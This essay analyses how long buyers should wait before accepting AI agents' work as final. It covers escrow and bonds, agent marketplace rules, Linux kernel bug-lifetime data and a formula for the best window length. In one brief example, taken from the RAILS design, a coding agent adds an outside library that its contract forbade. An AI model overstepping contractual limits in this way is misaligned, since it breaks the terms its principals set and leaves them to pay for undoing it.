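# How long to wait before accepting AI work as final when its errors surface late

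## What a challenge window is and what it decides

A challenge window is the period after someone delivers work during which others can contest it before it becomes final. Its length has become a practical question because companies now give whole jobs to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Someone then has to decide when to accept the result and release payment.

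Suppose a software company hires an AI agent for $2,000 to write a billing module, which calculates what each customer owes and charges their card. The agent's operator also deposits a $1,000 bond, which it loses if someone proves an error in the module. The challenge window opens at delivery, when the agent hands over the code and reports the job done, say on 1 March, and lasts for a time T. A challenger is anyone who examines the module during the window and may contest it, such as the buyer, an auditor or perhaps another AI agent. If nobody contests the work, settlement follows. The parties then treat the module as final, the operator collects the fee and takes back the bond, and the buyer gives up the right to reverse the deal. Any remedy the buyer still has after settlement, such as a warranty, an insurance policy or a lawsuit, is called recourse.

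The module charges annual subscribers twice if they change plan shortly before they renew. The buyer's engineers read the code, run their tests and find nothing wrong. The first affected customer appears the following February, eleven months after a two-week window would have closed. An error that a reasonable inspection at delivery would not reveal is a latent error.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, make a dispute period part of a general scheme for handing tasks to AI agents. The three authors, who work at Google DeepMind, start from verification: the delegator (whoever hands over the task) can inspect the result, pay a third party to audit it, rely on a cryptographic proof that the right program ran, or have several agents judge the result and reward those who side with the majority. They concede that such checks fail and that some errors come to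 light long after the task has closed. So they add a procedure for disputes:

- Before starting, the agent places a stake in escrow under a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out money by fixed rules.
- On delivery, the rules presume the work good. The delegator can upset that presumption only by making a formal challenge within a set period and depositing a sum that matches the agent's stake.
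- If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it, and the contract releases or confiscates the stake.
- If the error surfaces after the period has ended, the agent's reputation score falls.

Optimistic rollups, which process blockchain transactions in bulk, presume correctness in the same way. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that users of these rollups typically wait days to withdraw money to the main chain.

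Tomašev and colleagues do not say how long the dispute period should be or how to choose its length. Their reputation penalty also does little for the billing customer, which refunds its double-charged subscribers in February but recovers nothing from the agent. The penalty gives later buyers a warning only if the operator still trades under the same name.

### Four choices

Whoever sets up a challenge window has to decide what to hold back while the window is open, who may contest the work, what starts and stops the window, and what still applies after it closes.

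A payment system can hold the seller's fee until the challenge window ends or release it earlier. On Abba Baba, a marketplace where AI agents hire one another, a smart contract locks the buyer's payment until the window ends, according to Abba Baba's *Settlement Layer* (2026), which describes contracts on a test network. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) specifies sales in which the seller gets paid on evidence of delivery while the buyer can still object. If the objection succeeds, the refund comes out of the seller's account, then out of reserves and delayed proceeds from the seller's sales, and as a last resort from the operator of the payment system.

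A mixture is also possible. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives an example close to the billing module. A coding agent stakes $500 of its own money on a $1,500 job to repair a payments service that charges customers twice when a notice arrives twice. The agent fixes the bug but adds an outside library that the contract forbade. The system pays out $1,300, keeps $200 to cover the cost of removing the library, and holds the $500 through a 24-hour appeal window.

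Proposals differ on who may contest the work. Tomašev and colleagues give that right to the delegator, while *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) extends it to any agent that posts a deposit. *ADRP* (2026), an individual IETF draft and not yet a standard, lets an agent raise a flag, which lapses unless the person or firm the agent acts for confirms it. Only that person or firm can file a binding dispute, for a fee.

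Letting strangers challenge helps only if they expect to gain by it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, put this as a formula. Let B be the bond at risk, γB the challenger's own deposit, c the cost of inspecting the claim and q the challenger's estimate of the chance of winning. The expected gain is qB − (1 − q)γB − c, which is positive only when

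q > (γ + c/B) / (1 + γ).

With equal deposits and a negligible inspection cost, a challenger must be more than 50 percent sure of winning to expect a profit. The threshold is higher if the winner receives only part of the loser's deposit. UMA runs a service on which people assert facts for smart contracts to act on and others may dispute them. Its *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives a successful challenger half of the loser's bond, so that a cheat who has been caught can't get everything back by rushing to dispute his own claim. With $10,000 on each side, a challenger stands to win $5,000 or lose $10,000, and so must be more than two-thirds sure even if inspection costs nothing. Inspecting a billing module takes a lot of work, and a stranger who can win at most $1,000 will not spend a week reading the code, so in practice only the buyer is left to challenge.

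The clock usually starts when the seller submits the work, but marketplaces differ over what stops or restarts it. On dealwork.ai, another marketplace for agents, an open dispute blocks the release of funds, as *What Happens When an Escrow Contract Expires* explains. On Moltlaunch, a request for revision resets the timer, according to Moltlaunch's *How escrow works*. Upwork, where the freelancers are human, restarts the review period when the freelancer resubmits. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty*, each ruling on a dispute opens a new challenge period, and the result becomes final once one of these periods passes without opposition. None of these periods depends on whether the work has met the conditions that would expose a fault. For the billing module, such a period would have to last until some annual customers had changed plan and renewed.

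Challenge windows differ most in what recourse remains after they close. Abba Baba has an AI system rule on disputes, and its *Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026) allows no appeal. The result on the blockchain stands, though the company may pay compensation separately in extreme cases. Upwork's *Why was money released without my approval* gives clients more options. For 30 days after the release of funds, the client can ask Upwork to mediate, and for up to 180 days the client can ask for a refund, which the freelancer can refuse. Mohammadkhani and colleagues allow refunds through their system for at least 30 days by default. They stress that any warranty or consumer-protection duty continues after that date and remains the parties' responsibility outside the system. Compensation for harm done by AI agents may be limited. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with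 Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

### What a challenge window is not

With a challenge window, silence counts as approval, so anyone unhappy with the work has to object in time. Review before acceptance instead requires someone to approve the work. For example, *ERC-8183*, a draft standard by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), allows only an evaluator to mark a job completed.

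During a trial period, a buyer can return a product just because it doesn't suit them, whereas a challenger has to point to an error. A warranty matters only after the seller has been paid, when the buyer has to get some of the money back. A limitation period is the legal deadline for going to court. It may come with a long-stop, a date after which nobody can bring a claim, even for an error that nobody could have found earlier.

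### Idle waiting and provisional use

While the window runs, the company can either leave the billing module switched off (idle waiting) or run it on live customers while the fee and the bond stay locked (provisional use).

If the company waits without using the work, it loses the benefit of what it ordered and learns little about its faults, because a fault in renewals shows up only when somebody renews. Using the work provisionally reduces the cost of waiting to the interest on the locked money, which is about 66 cents a day on $3,000 at 8 percent annual interest. But customers may get wrong bills before anyone objects, so provisional use makes sense mainly where the company can undo or pay for the damage.

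Bindschaedler and colleagues draw that line explicitly. Their system compensates for damage that agents do to databases, code repositories and cloud services, and each claim stays open to challenge for a while before it pays out. The agent keeps working in the meantime, and it may take a further action as long as the bond covers the open claims plus the largest payout the new action could trigger. They admit only harm that the parties can bound and measure beforehand, such as an over-broad deletion that a backup mostly repairs, and they exclude data leaks and irreversible transfers. By that test, double charges on a billing module would probably qualify, since the company can refund them, but leaked card numbers would not.

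Someone else can also wait for the challenge window to close. UMA calls this party a "designated waiter" and gives the example of Across, a service for moving money between blockchains. A relayer sends the user the funds almost at once, collects reimbursement some hours later, after the window closes, and earns a fee. A financier could do the same for the billing agent, paying most of the $2,000 on delivery and bearing the risk of a successful challenge.

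### The windows that marketplaces set

Agent marketplaces publish challenge windows that range from none to a week. dealwork.ai used to release funds as soon as an agent marked a contract complete, but it now offers a choice of window for each contract, as described in *Per-Contract Auto-Release Windows*. Under nullpath's documented rules, the wait depends on the agent's record, while in Masumi's *Refunds & Disputes* the seller sets it. Upwork's rule for human freelancers is included for comparison.

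| Marketplace | Length of the window | Who or what fixes it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abba Baba | 5 minutes by default in the application, 1 hour in the underlying contract; 5 minutes to 24 hours allowed | The parties, when they open the escrow | Complex work needs longer; buyers should not hold funds hostage |
| dealwork.ai, in *Per-Contract Auto-Release Windows* | 24, 48 or 72 hours, or 7 days | The buyer, for each contract | Time for automated tests, human review or a compliance audit |
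| Moltlaunch | 24 hours | The platform | Protects agents from buyers who stop answering |
| nullpath | None for trusted agents, 24 hours for new ones, 7 days where clients dispute more than 10% of jobs | The agent's track record | Clients can dispute failed or fraudulent work; agents can count on payment |
| Masumi | No single figure | The seller | Protects both sides |
| Upwork | 14 days | The terms of service | None |

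In Abba Baba's example of the five-minute default, a seller submits proof of delivery at 3:00 p.m. and the money goes out at 3:06. That may be enough time for a buyer that is itself a program and checks a data file on arrival, but a person could not review the billing module that quickly.

The reasons in the table are sensible, but they only cover how long a known check takes to run or how long a seller should have to wait for a silent buyer. nullpath's use of track records is rather weaker. An agent qualifies for instant payment with a reputation score of 60 and ten successful jobs, and it could finish ten jobs in an afternoon, before any latent errors in them had time to appear.

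UMA, whose default challenge window is two hours, gives the fullest account of how to choose the length. It advises a day or more when large sums are at stake, payouts are rare, claims take thought and nobody is in a hurry, and gives insurance contracts as the typical example. Two hours is enough when requests are frequent, small and easy to judge, because the people who post bonds need their capital back for the next request. UMA considers two hours "usually plenty of time" for disputers to spot a bad claim. That is plausible for claims that anyone can check immediately, but much less so for code whose faults depend on what customers do months later.

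Research designs offer little more justification for the length of their challenge windows. Mohammadkhani and colleagues base the window on who vouches for delivery. They set no window where a blockchain can verify the outcome, about 24 hours where the buyer can compare a signed receipt with the seller's records, and about 72 hours where the only evidence is the seller's word. Freelance work, the category nearest to the billing module, has no fixed window, and the seller waits until the buyer approves or an arbiter rules. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan defend their 24 hours as long enough to put together an appeal with new evidence and short enough not to tie up the collateral indefinitely. In general, they lengthen the wait as a job's risk score rises. The score has six inputs, including the value at stake, the agent's history and how hard its actions are to undo, but not the time errors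 take to surface. Hua and colleagues allow 30 days for claims after an agent's session ends and say only that they chose this number.

Choosing the window's length on better grounds requires the discovery curve, F(t), the share of errors that someone has found by time t after delivery. A window of length T catches the share F(T) and misses the rest. How much the misses matter depends on the error probability p, the chance that the delivered work contains a serious error, and on the avoidable loss L, how much more an error costs if it is found after settlement than before. Lengthening the window to catch more errors delays settlement, and each day of delay adds the holding cost h.

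The two sides conflict sharply in the billing case. The window would have to last about a year to catch the renewal fault. An operator that delivers ten such modules a month would then have 120 of them unsettled at any time, with $240,000 in fees still to come and $120,000 of its own money locked in bonds. At 8 percent interest, tying up that $360,000 would cost $28,800 a year, or 12 percent of the operator's fee income. A business with good margins might survive that if it could raise the capital, but many small operators could not. With a seven-day window, the longest that dealwork.ai offers, the same operator would have two or three modules outstanding, but all the February errors would reach customers after the fees had been paid and the bonds returned.

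## How late errors surface: discovery curves for software

How many errors a challenge window catches depends on how fast people find them. For software, past bug fixes give a fair idea of that speed, because developers keep a dated record of every change to their code.

### The constant-rate model

The discovery curve F(t) starts at zero on delivery and rises as people come across errors. How steeply it rises depends on the discovery rate b, the chance per day that someone finds an error that is still hidden. Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto proposed the best-known model of this kind in 1979:

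m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the number of errors people can expect to find by time t, a is the number they would find if they searched forever, and e is about 2.718. The formula follows if people find the same fraction b of the remaining errors every day. At first all a errors remain, so people find errors at a rate of ab per day, and the rate falls as fewer remain. Dividing m(t) by a gives the discovery curve, F(t) = 1 − e^(−bt).

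If b is 0.01 per day, people find half of the errors in 69 days and 97 percent within a year. If b is 0.001, they need nearly two years to find half, and they find only 31 percent within a year. Under a constant rate, the mean time to discovery is 1/b and the median is 0.69/b, so a quick test of whether real data fit a constant rate is to check whether the median is about 69 percent of the mean.

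A constant rate is a strong assumption. It holds only if all errors are equally easy to find, and one that has gone unnoticed for three years is as likely to be found tomorrow as one delivered this morning. People must also use and inspect the software equally hard throughout, and their repairs must not add new errors. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, report that other researchers have disputed the accuracy of such models, most of which describe a single fixed version of a program. In some of the data they cite, discoveries did not slow down at all, or may have slowed only because people searched less.

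### Twenty years of Linux kernel bugs

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers and on Android phones. When its developers fix a bug, they can add a line starting with "Fixes:" that names the earlier change that caused it. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected every such line from 2005 to January 2026 and counted the days between the change that caused each bug and its fix. The 125,183 bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57 percent within a year, but 13.5 percent lasted more than five years and 4.2 percent more than ten.

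The median is only a third of the mean, so a constant rate does not fit. The table compares Qu's figures with the predictions of three simple curves.

| | Qu's figures | Constant rate matched to the mean | Constant rate matched to the first year | Two groups of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Median lifetime | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
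| Fixed within one year | 57% | 38% | 57% | 57% |
| Lasting over five years | 13.5% | 9% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| Lasting over ten years | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 4.2% |

A constant rate fitted to the first year underestimates the number of bugs that last beyond five years by a factor of nine. A buyer who has watched a product for a year would naturally make this kind of estimate.

The last column is based on a model with two groups of bugs, each found at its own constant rate. A little over half are easy to find and last about six months on average, and the rest are harder and last an average of 4.3 years. The model's three parameters were chosen to match the one-, five- and ten-year shares, but its mean and median are about right too. People find the easy bugs first, so the average discovery rate among the remaining bugs drops from about 0.3 percent a day at the start to less than 0.1 percent after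 two years. On this curve a seven-day window would catch about 2 percent of the bugs, although yearly figures are a poor guide to the first few days.

Real bugs surely fall into more than two groups. In Qu's data, race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations run in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average. Null-pointer errors, which tend to crash the system at once, lasted 2.2 years. Bugs in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars and industrial machines, lasted 4.2 years, compared with 1.4 years for bugs in graphics code, which gets much more automated testing. The averages by type are rough because Qu assigned types by searching developers' messages for keywords. In Qu's follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?*, about 68,000 bugs have no type.

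One of the bugs, a memory leak, stayed hidden for 19 years. A developer introduced it in August 2006 while fixing a deadlock in the kernel's network filtering code, and it was fixed only in August 2025. Triggering the leak required running a particular test script in a loop for about 20 minutes. The case also violates the model's assumption that repairs add no new errors.

### What the kernel figures leave out

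Qu could measure a bug's lifetime only after someone had fixed it, so a bug from 2022 that will surface in 2030 is missing from the data. This problem, called right-censoring, occurs when observation stops before some lifetimes have ended, and it makes recent code look better than it is. Bugs from 2014 lasted 3.9 years on average and bugs from 2022 only 0.8, but by January 2026 no bug from 2022 could have lasted much more than four years.

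Qu warns about this and prefers to compare the share of bugs fixed within a year, which rose from 54 percent for bugs introduced in 2018 to 69 percent for those introduced in 2022. That comparison is fairer, but censoring still affects it because the total leaves out undiscovered bugs. If the same two-group curve had applied to both years, the first-year share measured in January 2026 would have been about 62 percent for the 2018 bugs and about 70 percent for the 2022 bugs. Censoring alone could therefore account for more than half of the rise.

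Qu lists 1,033 bugs from 2010, none of them fixed within a year, which can't be true of the kernel as a whole. The likely explanation is the "Fixes:" line. Keller (2014) added instructions for it to the kernel's guide for contributors, *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*, and still called it new. A developer who fixed a 2010 bug in 2011 would hardly ever have written one, so the data contain only the 2010 bugs that survived until the practice caught on. This also explains why their average lifetime is 9.9 years. Qu describes the rise from 0 to 69 percent in bugs fixed within a year as real progress and credits better testing tools. Testing has improved a lot since 2010, but the 0 percent figure isn't evidence of that improvement.

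Only 28 percent of the about 448,000 kernel changes that mention a fix in some form carry the line. Qu thinks well-documented bugs tend to be the more serious ones. Very old bugs may also be underrepresented, since they take more work to trace to their source and the record goes back only to 2005. Comparisons between parts of the kernel also need some care, because the networking developers began to insist on the line before others did, according to a reader in LWN's *Comments on "Development statistics for 6.17"* (2025).

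Undiscovered defects in recent code also make it harder to predict where bugs are. In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) studied more than 4,000 defects in 19 open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They had earlier found that most defects in a project stayed dormant, or undiscovered, for more than a fifth of its releases. One file in the BookKeeper project looked clean in releases 7 and 8, but a check after release 11 would have marked it as defective in both. Prediction software trained on such records missed more of the real defects. Leaving out the files that looked clean in the latest release raised the share it caught by about 30 percent. Track records like the ones nullpath uses for instant payment have the same weakness, because recent work can look clean before its errors are found.

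### Security vulnerabilities last longer

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how long 5,914 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) lasted in 11 open-source projects, from the first change that contributed to each flaw to the last change that fixed it. Most of the flaws had no recorded start date, so the researchers estimated it from the history of the affected code and tested the method on 1,171 cases where the origin was known.

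The average lifetime was about four years, but it varied widely between projects. It was about two years for Chromium, the browser code behind Chrome, and seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of internet traffic. The researchers found that a constant discovery rate describes these lifetimes reasonably well. At a constant rate, a one-year window would catch 39 percent of the vulnerabilities in Chromium and 13 percent of those in OpenSSL.

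A constant rate works for vulnerabilities but not for kernel bugs in general, perhaps because few vulnerabilities are easy to find. An ordinary bug annoys users until somebody reports it, whereas a vulnerability can have no visible effect until someone looks for it. The hard group in the two-group curve has a mean lifetime of 4.3 years, close to the average for vulnerabilities, although that may be a coincidence.

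Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between types of vulnerability within a project, while Qu's averages for bug types differ by a factor of two or more. Qu's categories are cruder, but the sample is much larger and includes many bugs that are not vulnerabilities, so both results could be right. The project seems a safer guide than the bug type when choosing how long to wait.

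These figures come from before AI systems searched code at scale, and even then the average age of the vulnerabilities fixed each year was rising as the code got older.

### Exposure and calendar time

Testing can't find some errors until something around them changes. The best evidence comes from Syzbot, a Google system that has continuously fuzzed the Linux kernel since 2017, which means feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs to make it crash. In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian worked out when Syzbot could first have found each of 695 bugs it had reported. They rebuilt earlier versions of the kernel and the fuzzer, reran the tests, and narrowed the search to the change that had made each bug possible to find.

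Syzbot could have found 32 percent of the bugs from the start, but 40 percent stayed hidden for more than 258 days. For bugs older than Syzbot, the researchers counted only from when it began to run, so the full delays were longer.

The hidden bugs usually surfaced after something else changed. Changes to other kernel code revealed 23 percent of them. Another 21 percent appeared after someone extended the fuzzer to call more of the kernel's functions, and 14 percent after developers fixed a different bug that had kept crashing the system first. One USB driver had mishandled certain requests since February 2015, but the requests failed without causing a crash. In May 2021 a developer added a warning for that situation, and Syzbot reported the bug two days later.

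Searching harder would not have helped with these bugs. Bursey and colleagues ran the fuzzer with different amounts of computing power and found that going from 5 to 20 virtual machines cut the time to find three-quarters of the reachable bugs from 44 hours to 12. But they found no correlation between how long a bug was hidden and how long it then took to find, and they concluded that the two delays need separate remedies. They checked 50 results by hand and 45 were correct. They also left out bugs they could not reproduce reliably, many of them race conditions, so the sample leans towards the easier cases.

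Planted faults behave similarly. Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025), in *Latent Mutants*, inserted 131,308 small faults into 13 Java projects and followed them through later versions. The existing tests missed about 11 percent of them at first. A small share of those came to light within the following year, after an average of 104 days and 136 revisions, when developers added a test or changed related code. Without such changes, they would have stayed hidden.

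So the calendar is often the wrong clock. A better one counts exposure, the number of occasions on which the error could have come to light. If each occasion has a chance q of revealing the error, the chance that someone has seen it after n occasions is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose one in 500 annual renewals in the billing module follows a late change of plan and produces a double charge that the customer reports. After 1,000 renewals, the chance that the company has heard about the fault is 86 percent. A company with 5,000 renewals a month reaches 1,000 in six days, while one with 50 a month needs 20 months. A 30-day window would be generous for the first company and far too short for the second.

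Alexopoulos and colleagues mention models that account for this by replacing calendar time with a product's market share or with the total months of use across all its users. These measures work well for errors that ordinary use reveals, but less well for security flaws, where the relevant exposure is to people who know how to look.

Whether the author stays around also matters. In Qu's data, developers who fixed their own bugs did so after 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years when someone else made the fix. Part of the gap must come from people correcting fresh mistakes in code they are still working on. Still, an AI agent that delivers a module and moves on won't be there to notice errors unless the contract requires it to return.

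### Finding an error and repairing it

Qu's lifetimes end when developers fix a bug, but a challenger can act as soon as someone finds it, so the lifetimes also include the time that repair takes. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured that time for 6,946 kernel bugs that Syzbot had found and developers had fixed. The median time from first crash to fix was 35 days and the mean was 138 days, and 13 percent of the bugs took more than a year.

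Much of that time is spent waiting. For bugs whose full history could be reconstructed, an average of 51 percent of the delay passed before anyone posted a first attempt at a fix. Another 35 percent came after developers had accepted the fix, while Syzbot confirmed that the crash was gone. The median delay has stayed at roughly three weeks since 2019, so better tools for finding bugs did not make repairs faster.

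Repair is thus a small part of a typical bug's life, 35 days against a median of 0.7 years, though the two studies cover different sets of bugs. The real discovery curve should run about a month ahead of Qu's for most bugs, and further ahead for the few that take very long to repair. Errors that are hard to find can still be quick to fix. Race conditions stay hidden longest, but data races, a common kind of race condition, had a median repair time of only 15 days, among the shortest of any type.

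People can also find an error without being able to demonstrate it. Nearly 27 percent of the bugs that Bai and colleagues studied had no reproducer, a small program that triggers the crash on demand. Developers fixed them anyway, but a challenger who has to prove an error to an arbiter would be in a weaker position.

### AI bug finders in 2026

In 2026, AI tools helped people find far more bugs in the Linux kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains its stable versions, published a chart in August of the vulnerabilities fixed in each release. A Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), gives about 500 per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, over 1,000 from 7.0 and over 1,500 in 7.2. Kroah-Hartman joked that some random tools had recently become a little better at finding bugs. AI-assisted analysis found several of the flaws in Intel's graphics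 driver, already one of the best-tested parts of the kernel.

On 4 November OpenAI announced an even larger set of flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that, in a single run, the company's system confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. That would leave about 630 new ones, still more than developers used to fix in a whole release.

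Repairs have not kept up with discovery everywhere. Bai and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 disclosed to them. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) describes how Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, responded to the number of bugs being found by moving to a two-week cycle for stable updates.

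So far, these tools seem to be mostly clearing out old errors rather than finding new ones sooner. Kroah-Hartman confirmed that the chart counts flaws that developers fixed, not flaws they had just introduced, and it is hard to believe that developers suddenly began to write three times as many. The chart does not give the ages of the flaws, but Qu's lifetimes allow a rough estimate. If bugs enter the kernel at a steady pace and follow the two-group curve, about 70 percent of those present on any given day are more than a year old, and their average age is nearly four years. A tool that searches the whole kernel at once will therefore find mostly old bugs.

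By Qu's count, 60 percent of the bugs that developers fixed in 2024 and 2025 were less than about two years old. If the tools are working through a backlog of old bugs, the 2026 data should show a sharp drop in that share. The average lifetime of fixed bugs would then rise, which could look like slower discovery even though discovery had sped up.

Syzbot went through such a phase. In Bursey and colleagues' sample, 37 percent of the bugs it found in 2020 had been introduced that year. By 2023 the share was 63 percent, because the fuzzer had already found many of the older bugs it could reach and was mostly catching new ones. AI tools may well do the same, which would raise b for new code considerably. To measure by how much, someone will have to follow the bugs introduced in 2026 for a year or two and compare them with those of earlier years at the same age.

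Tests on past bugs cannot yet show how well a model catches the ones that surface late. Qu trained a model to flag changes that introduce bugs, and it caught 92 percent of the bad changes from 2024 while raising a false alarm on 1.2 percent of the good ones. But people had found all of those 2024 bugs by January 2026, so the test could not include any that will stay hidden for five years. Some of the "good" changes may also turn out to contain bugs.

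AI tools also make a constant discovery rate less realistic for a challenge window. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so a new model's release can make many errors findable at once, much as an update to the fuzzer did for Syzbot. A buyer who scans the billing module on delivery and again six months later with a better model might learn more from the second scan than from the months of waiting. But at kernel prices, finding a single flaw would cost more than the $1,000 bond, although a small module should be far cheaper to scan.

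## Calculating the best length of a window

Software companies face much the same decision when they choose how long to test a program before releasing it. Testing catches some bugs while they are cheap to fix, but each day of it costs money and delays sales. In 1980 Kazu Okumoto and Amrit Goel, who had proposed the constant-rate model a year earlier, worked out when a company should stop testing. With a few substitutions, their answer gives the best length of a challenge window.

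### From release dates to settlement dates

Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out the 1980 method with three costs. Fixing a fault costs c1 during testing and a larger amount, c2, after release. Each day of testing costs c3, which can include the cost of delivering late. Testers expect to find m(T) faults by day T, out of a total of a. If the program stays in use for a long time, a company that releases it on day T can expect to pay

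c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T.

One more day of testing costs c3 and saves c2 − c1 on every fault found that day. At a constant discovery rate b, testers find ab·e^(−bT) faults a day, so the daily saving shrinks as testing goes on. It equals the daily cost at

t* = (1/b) ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If ab(c2 − c1) is no larger than c3, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the company should release the program at once.

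For a challenge window, settlement takes the place of release. The expected number of faults, a, becomes the error probability p. The extra cost of a late repair, c2 − c1, becomes the avoidable loss L, and the daily cost c3 becomes the holding cost h. The cost c1 drops out because the buyer pays it whenever the error comes to light. A window of length T then has an expected cost of

hT + pL(1 − F(T)).

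The first term is the cost of waiting. The second is the loss from an error that nobody finds in time, multiplied by the chance of that happening. Let f(t) be the slope of the discovery curve, meaning the share of errors that people find per day at time t. An extra day of waiting adds h to the cost and takes pL·f(T) off the expected loss, so the window should end when pL·f(T) has fallen to h. At a constant rate, f(T) is b·e^(−bT), and the best length is

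T* = (1/b) ln(pLb/h),

or zero if pLb is at most h.

### A worked example

Suppose the company leaves the billing module switched off during the window, which costs $20 a day. The company estimates a 5 percent chance of a serious error. An error found after settlement would cost it $20,000 more than one found before, mostly in refunds, lost customers and emergency repairs. With no window, the expected loss pL is $1,000.

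If people find 10 percent of the remaining hidden errors each day, waiting at first avoids about $100 of expected loss a day and costs $20 a day. The gain falls to $37 a day by day 10 and equals the cost at 16.1 days, so the best window, T*, is 10 × ln 5 days. This window catches 80 percent of the errors and cuts the expected cost from $1,000 to $522, of which $322 is the cost of waiting.

If people find only 0.1 percent of the hidden errors each day, the first day of waiting avoids $1 of expected loss but costs $20. Later days avoid less, so the best window is zero days.

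| Discovery rate per day | Best window | Errors caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 days | 98% | $98 |
| 0.1 | 16.1 days | 80% | $522 |
| 0.054 | 18.4 days | 63% | $738 |
| 0.03 | 13.5 days | 33% | $937 |
| 0.02 or less | None | 0% | $1,000 |
| Half the errors at 0.1, half at 0.001 | 9.4 days | 31% | $879 |

The best window gets longer as errors become harder to find, but only up to a point. For a given day T, the slope b·e^(−bT) is steepest when b = 1/T, and there it equals 1/(eT). So no constant rate can justify a window longer than

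pL/(eh),

which is 18.4 days in this example. The slope for a mixture of errors is the average of their separate slopes, so the same limit applies to any mixture of errors that people find at constant rates.

A looser limit applies to every discovery curve. A window is worth having only if it costs less than the loss it prevents, and it can't prevent more than pL, so it should last no longer than pL/h, which is 50 days here. A 90-day window on this module would lose money even if every error were certain to surface on day 90. A buyer can work out both limits without knowing anything about b.

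### Why late errors call for a shorter window

Waiting longer for slow errors can cost more than it saves, because the buyer pays for every day of the wait and no errors appear on most of those days. At a rate of 0.001, waiting the 693 days until half of the errors have surfaced would cost $13,860 and avoid an expected loss of $500.

When errors surface this slowly, a window of any length is worthwhile only if pL exceeds h/b, which is $20,000. At an error probability of 5 percent, L must exceed $400,000. If L is smaller, the buyer does better to settle early and rely on a remedy that lasts beyond settlement, such as a warranty or a bond that stays locked for longer.

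The kernel data suggest that most software contains both quick and slow errors. If half of the module's possible errors surface at a rate of 0.1 and half at 0.001, the best window is about 9.4 days. It catches 61 percent of the quick errors and 1 percent of the slow ones, so about 69 percent of all errors are still hidden when it closes. The slow errors hardly affect the best length, since ignoring them would shorten it by only six hours.

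The buyer can't avoid this problem by averaging the rates. The average of 0.1 and 0.001 is 0.0505, for which the formula gives a window of 18.3 days, nearly twice the right length. Using that window would lose about half of the $121 that the best window saves.

### Using the module while the money waits

With provisional use, the holding cost is only the interest on the locked $3,000, which is 66 cents a day. The avoidable loss falls too, because customers can now get wrong bills during the window as well as after it. The company can still lose the $2,000 fee by settling too early, and also the $1,000 bond if the rules award it to the buyer. So L is $3,000 and pL is $150.

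The best window for the quick errors grows from 16 days to 31 and catches 96 percent of them. The best window for the slow errors is still zero days, because the first day of waiting gains 15 cents and costs 66.

The renewal fault surfaces about eleven months after delivery. Interest at 8 percent over that time comes to 7.3 percent of the money held, so holding the money that long is worthwhile only if the chance of an error surfacing by then is above 7.3 percent. It isn't worthwhile if the chance is 5 percent, but it would be for an agent with a poor record. An operator that borrows at 20 percent would need a much shorter window or a higher fee.

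### Guessing the inputs

The formula treats p, L, h and b as known. A buyer can usually estimate h, but the other three are guesses, and p and b are hard to estimate separately. If challengers find few errors, the work may contain few, or the challengers may be slow to find them.

Rinsaka and Dohi (2004), in *Optimal Testing/Maintenance Design in a Software Development Project*, show how much the best testing period can depend on the choice of curve. They fitted three discovery curves to the first 70 faults from a real software project. With the same costs in each case, the best testing period was 359 time units for the constant-rate curve and 128 and 87 for the other two. The curves put the total number of faults at about 99, 75 and 72, respectively. The project's record contains 86, so the two curves that gave the shorter periods greatly underestimated how many faults were left, which a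 team choosing a curve after 70 faults could not have known.

Nagaraju and Fiondella (2020), in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, tested Okumoto and Goel's rule as a project manager would have to use it, with only the data available at the time. They used a record of 397 faults and assumed that a fault costs $100 to fix before release and $15,000 after, while testing costs $20 per unit of time. They refitted the curve every 500 units of time and checked whether the best release date had already passed.

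The criterion for release was first met at 30,500 units. Releasing then would have cost $2.32 million, 1.208 times the true minimum, which came at 79,397 units. Those costs imply that about 110 faults were still hidden at 30,500 units, compared with about 20 at 79,397.

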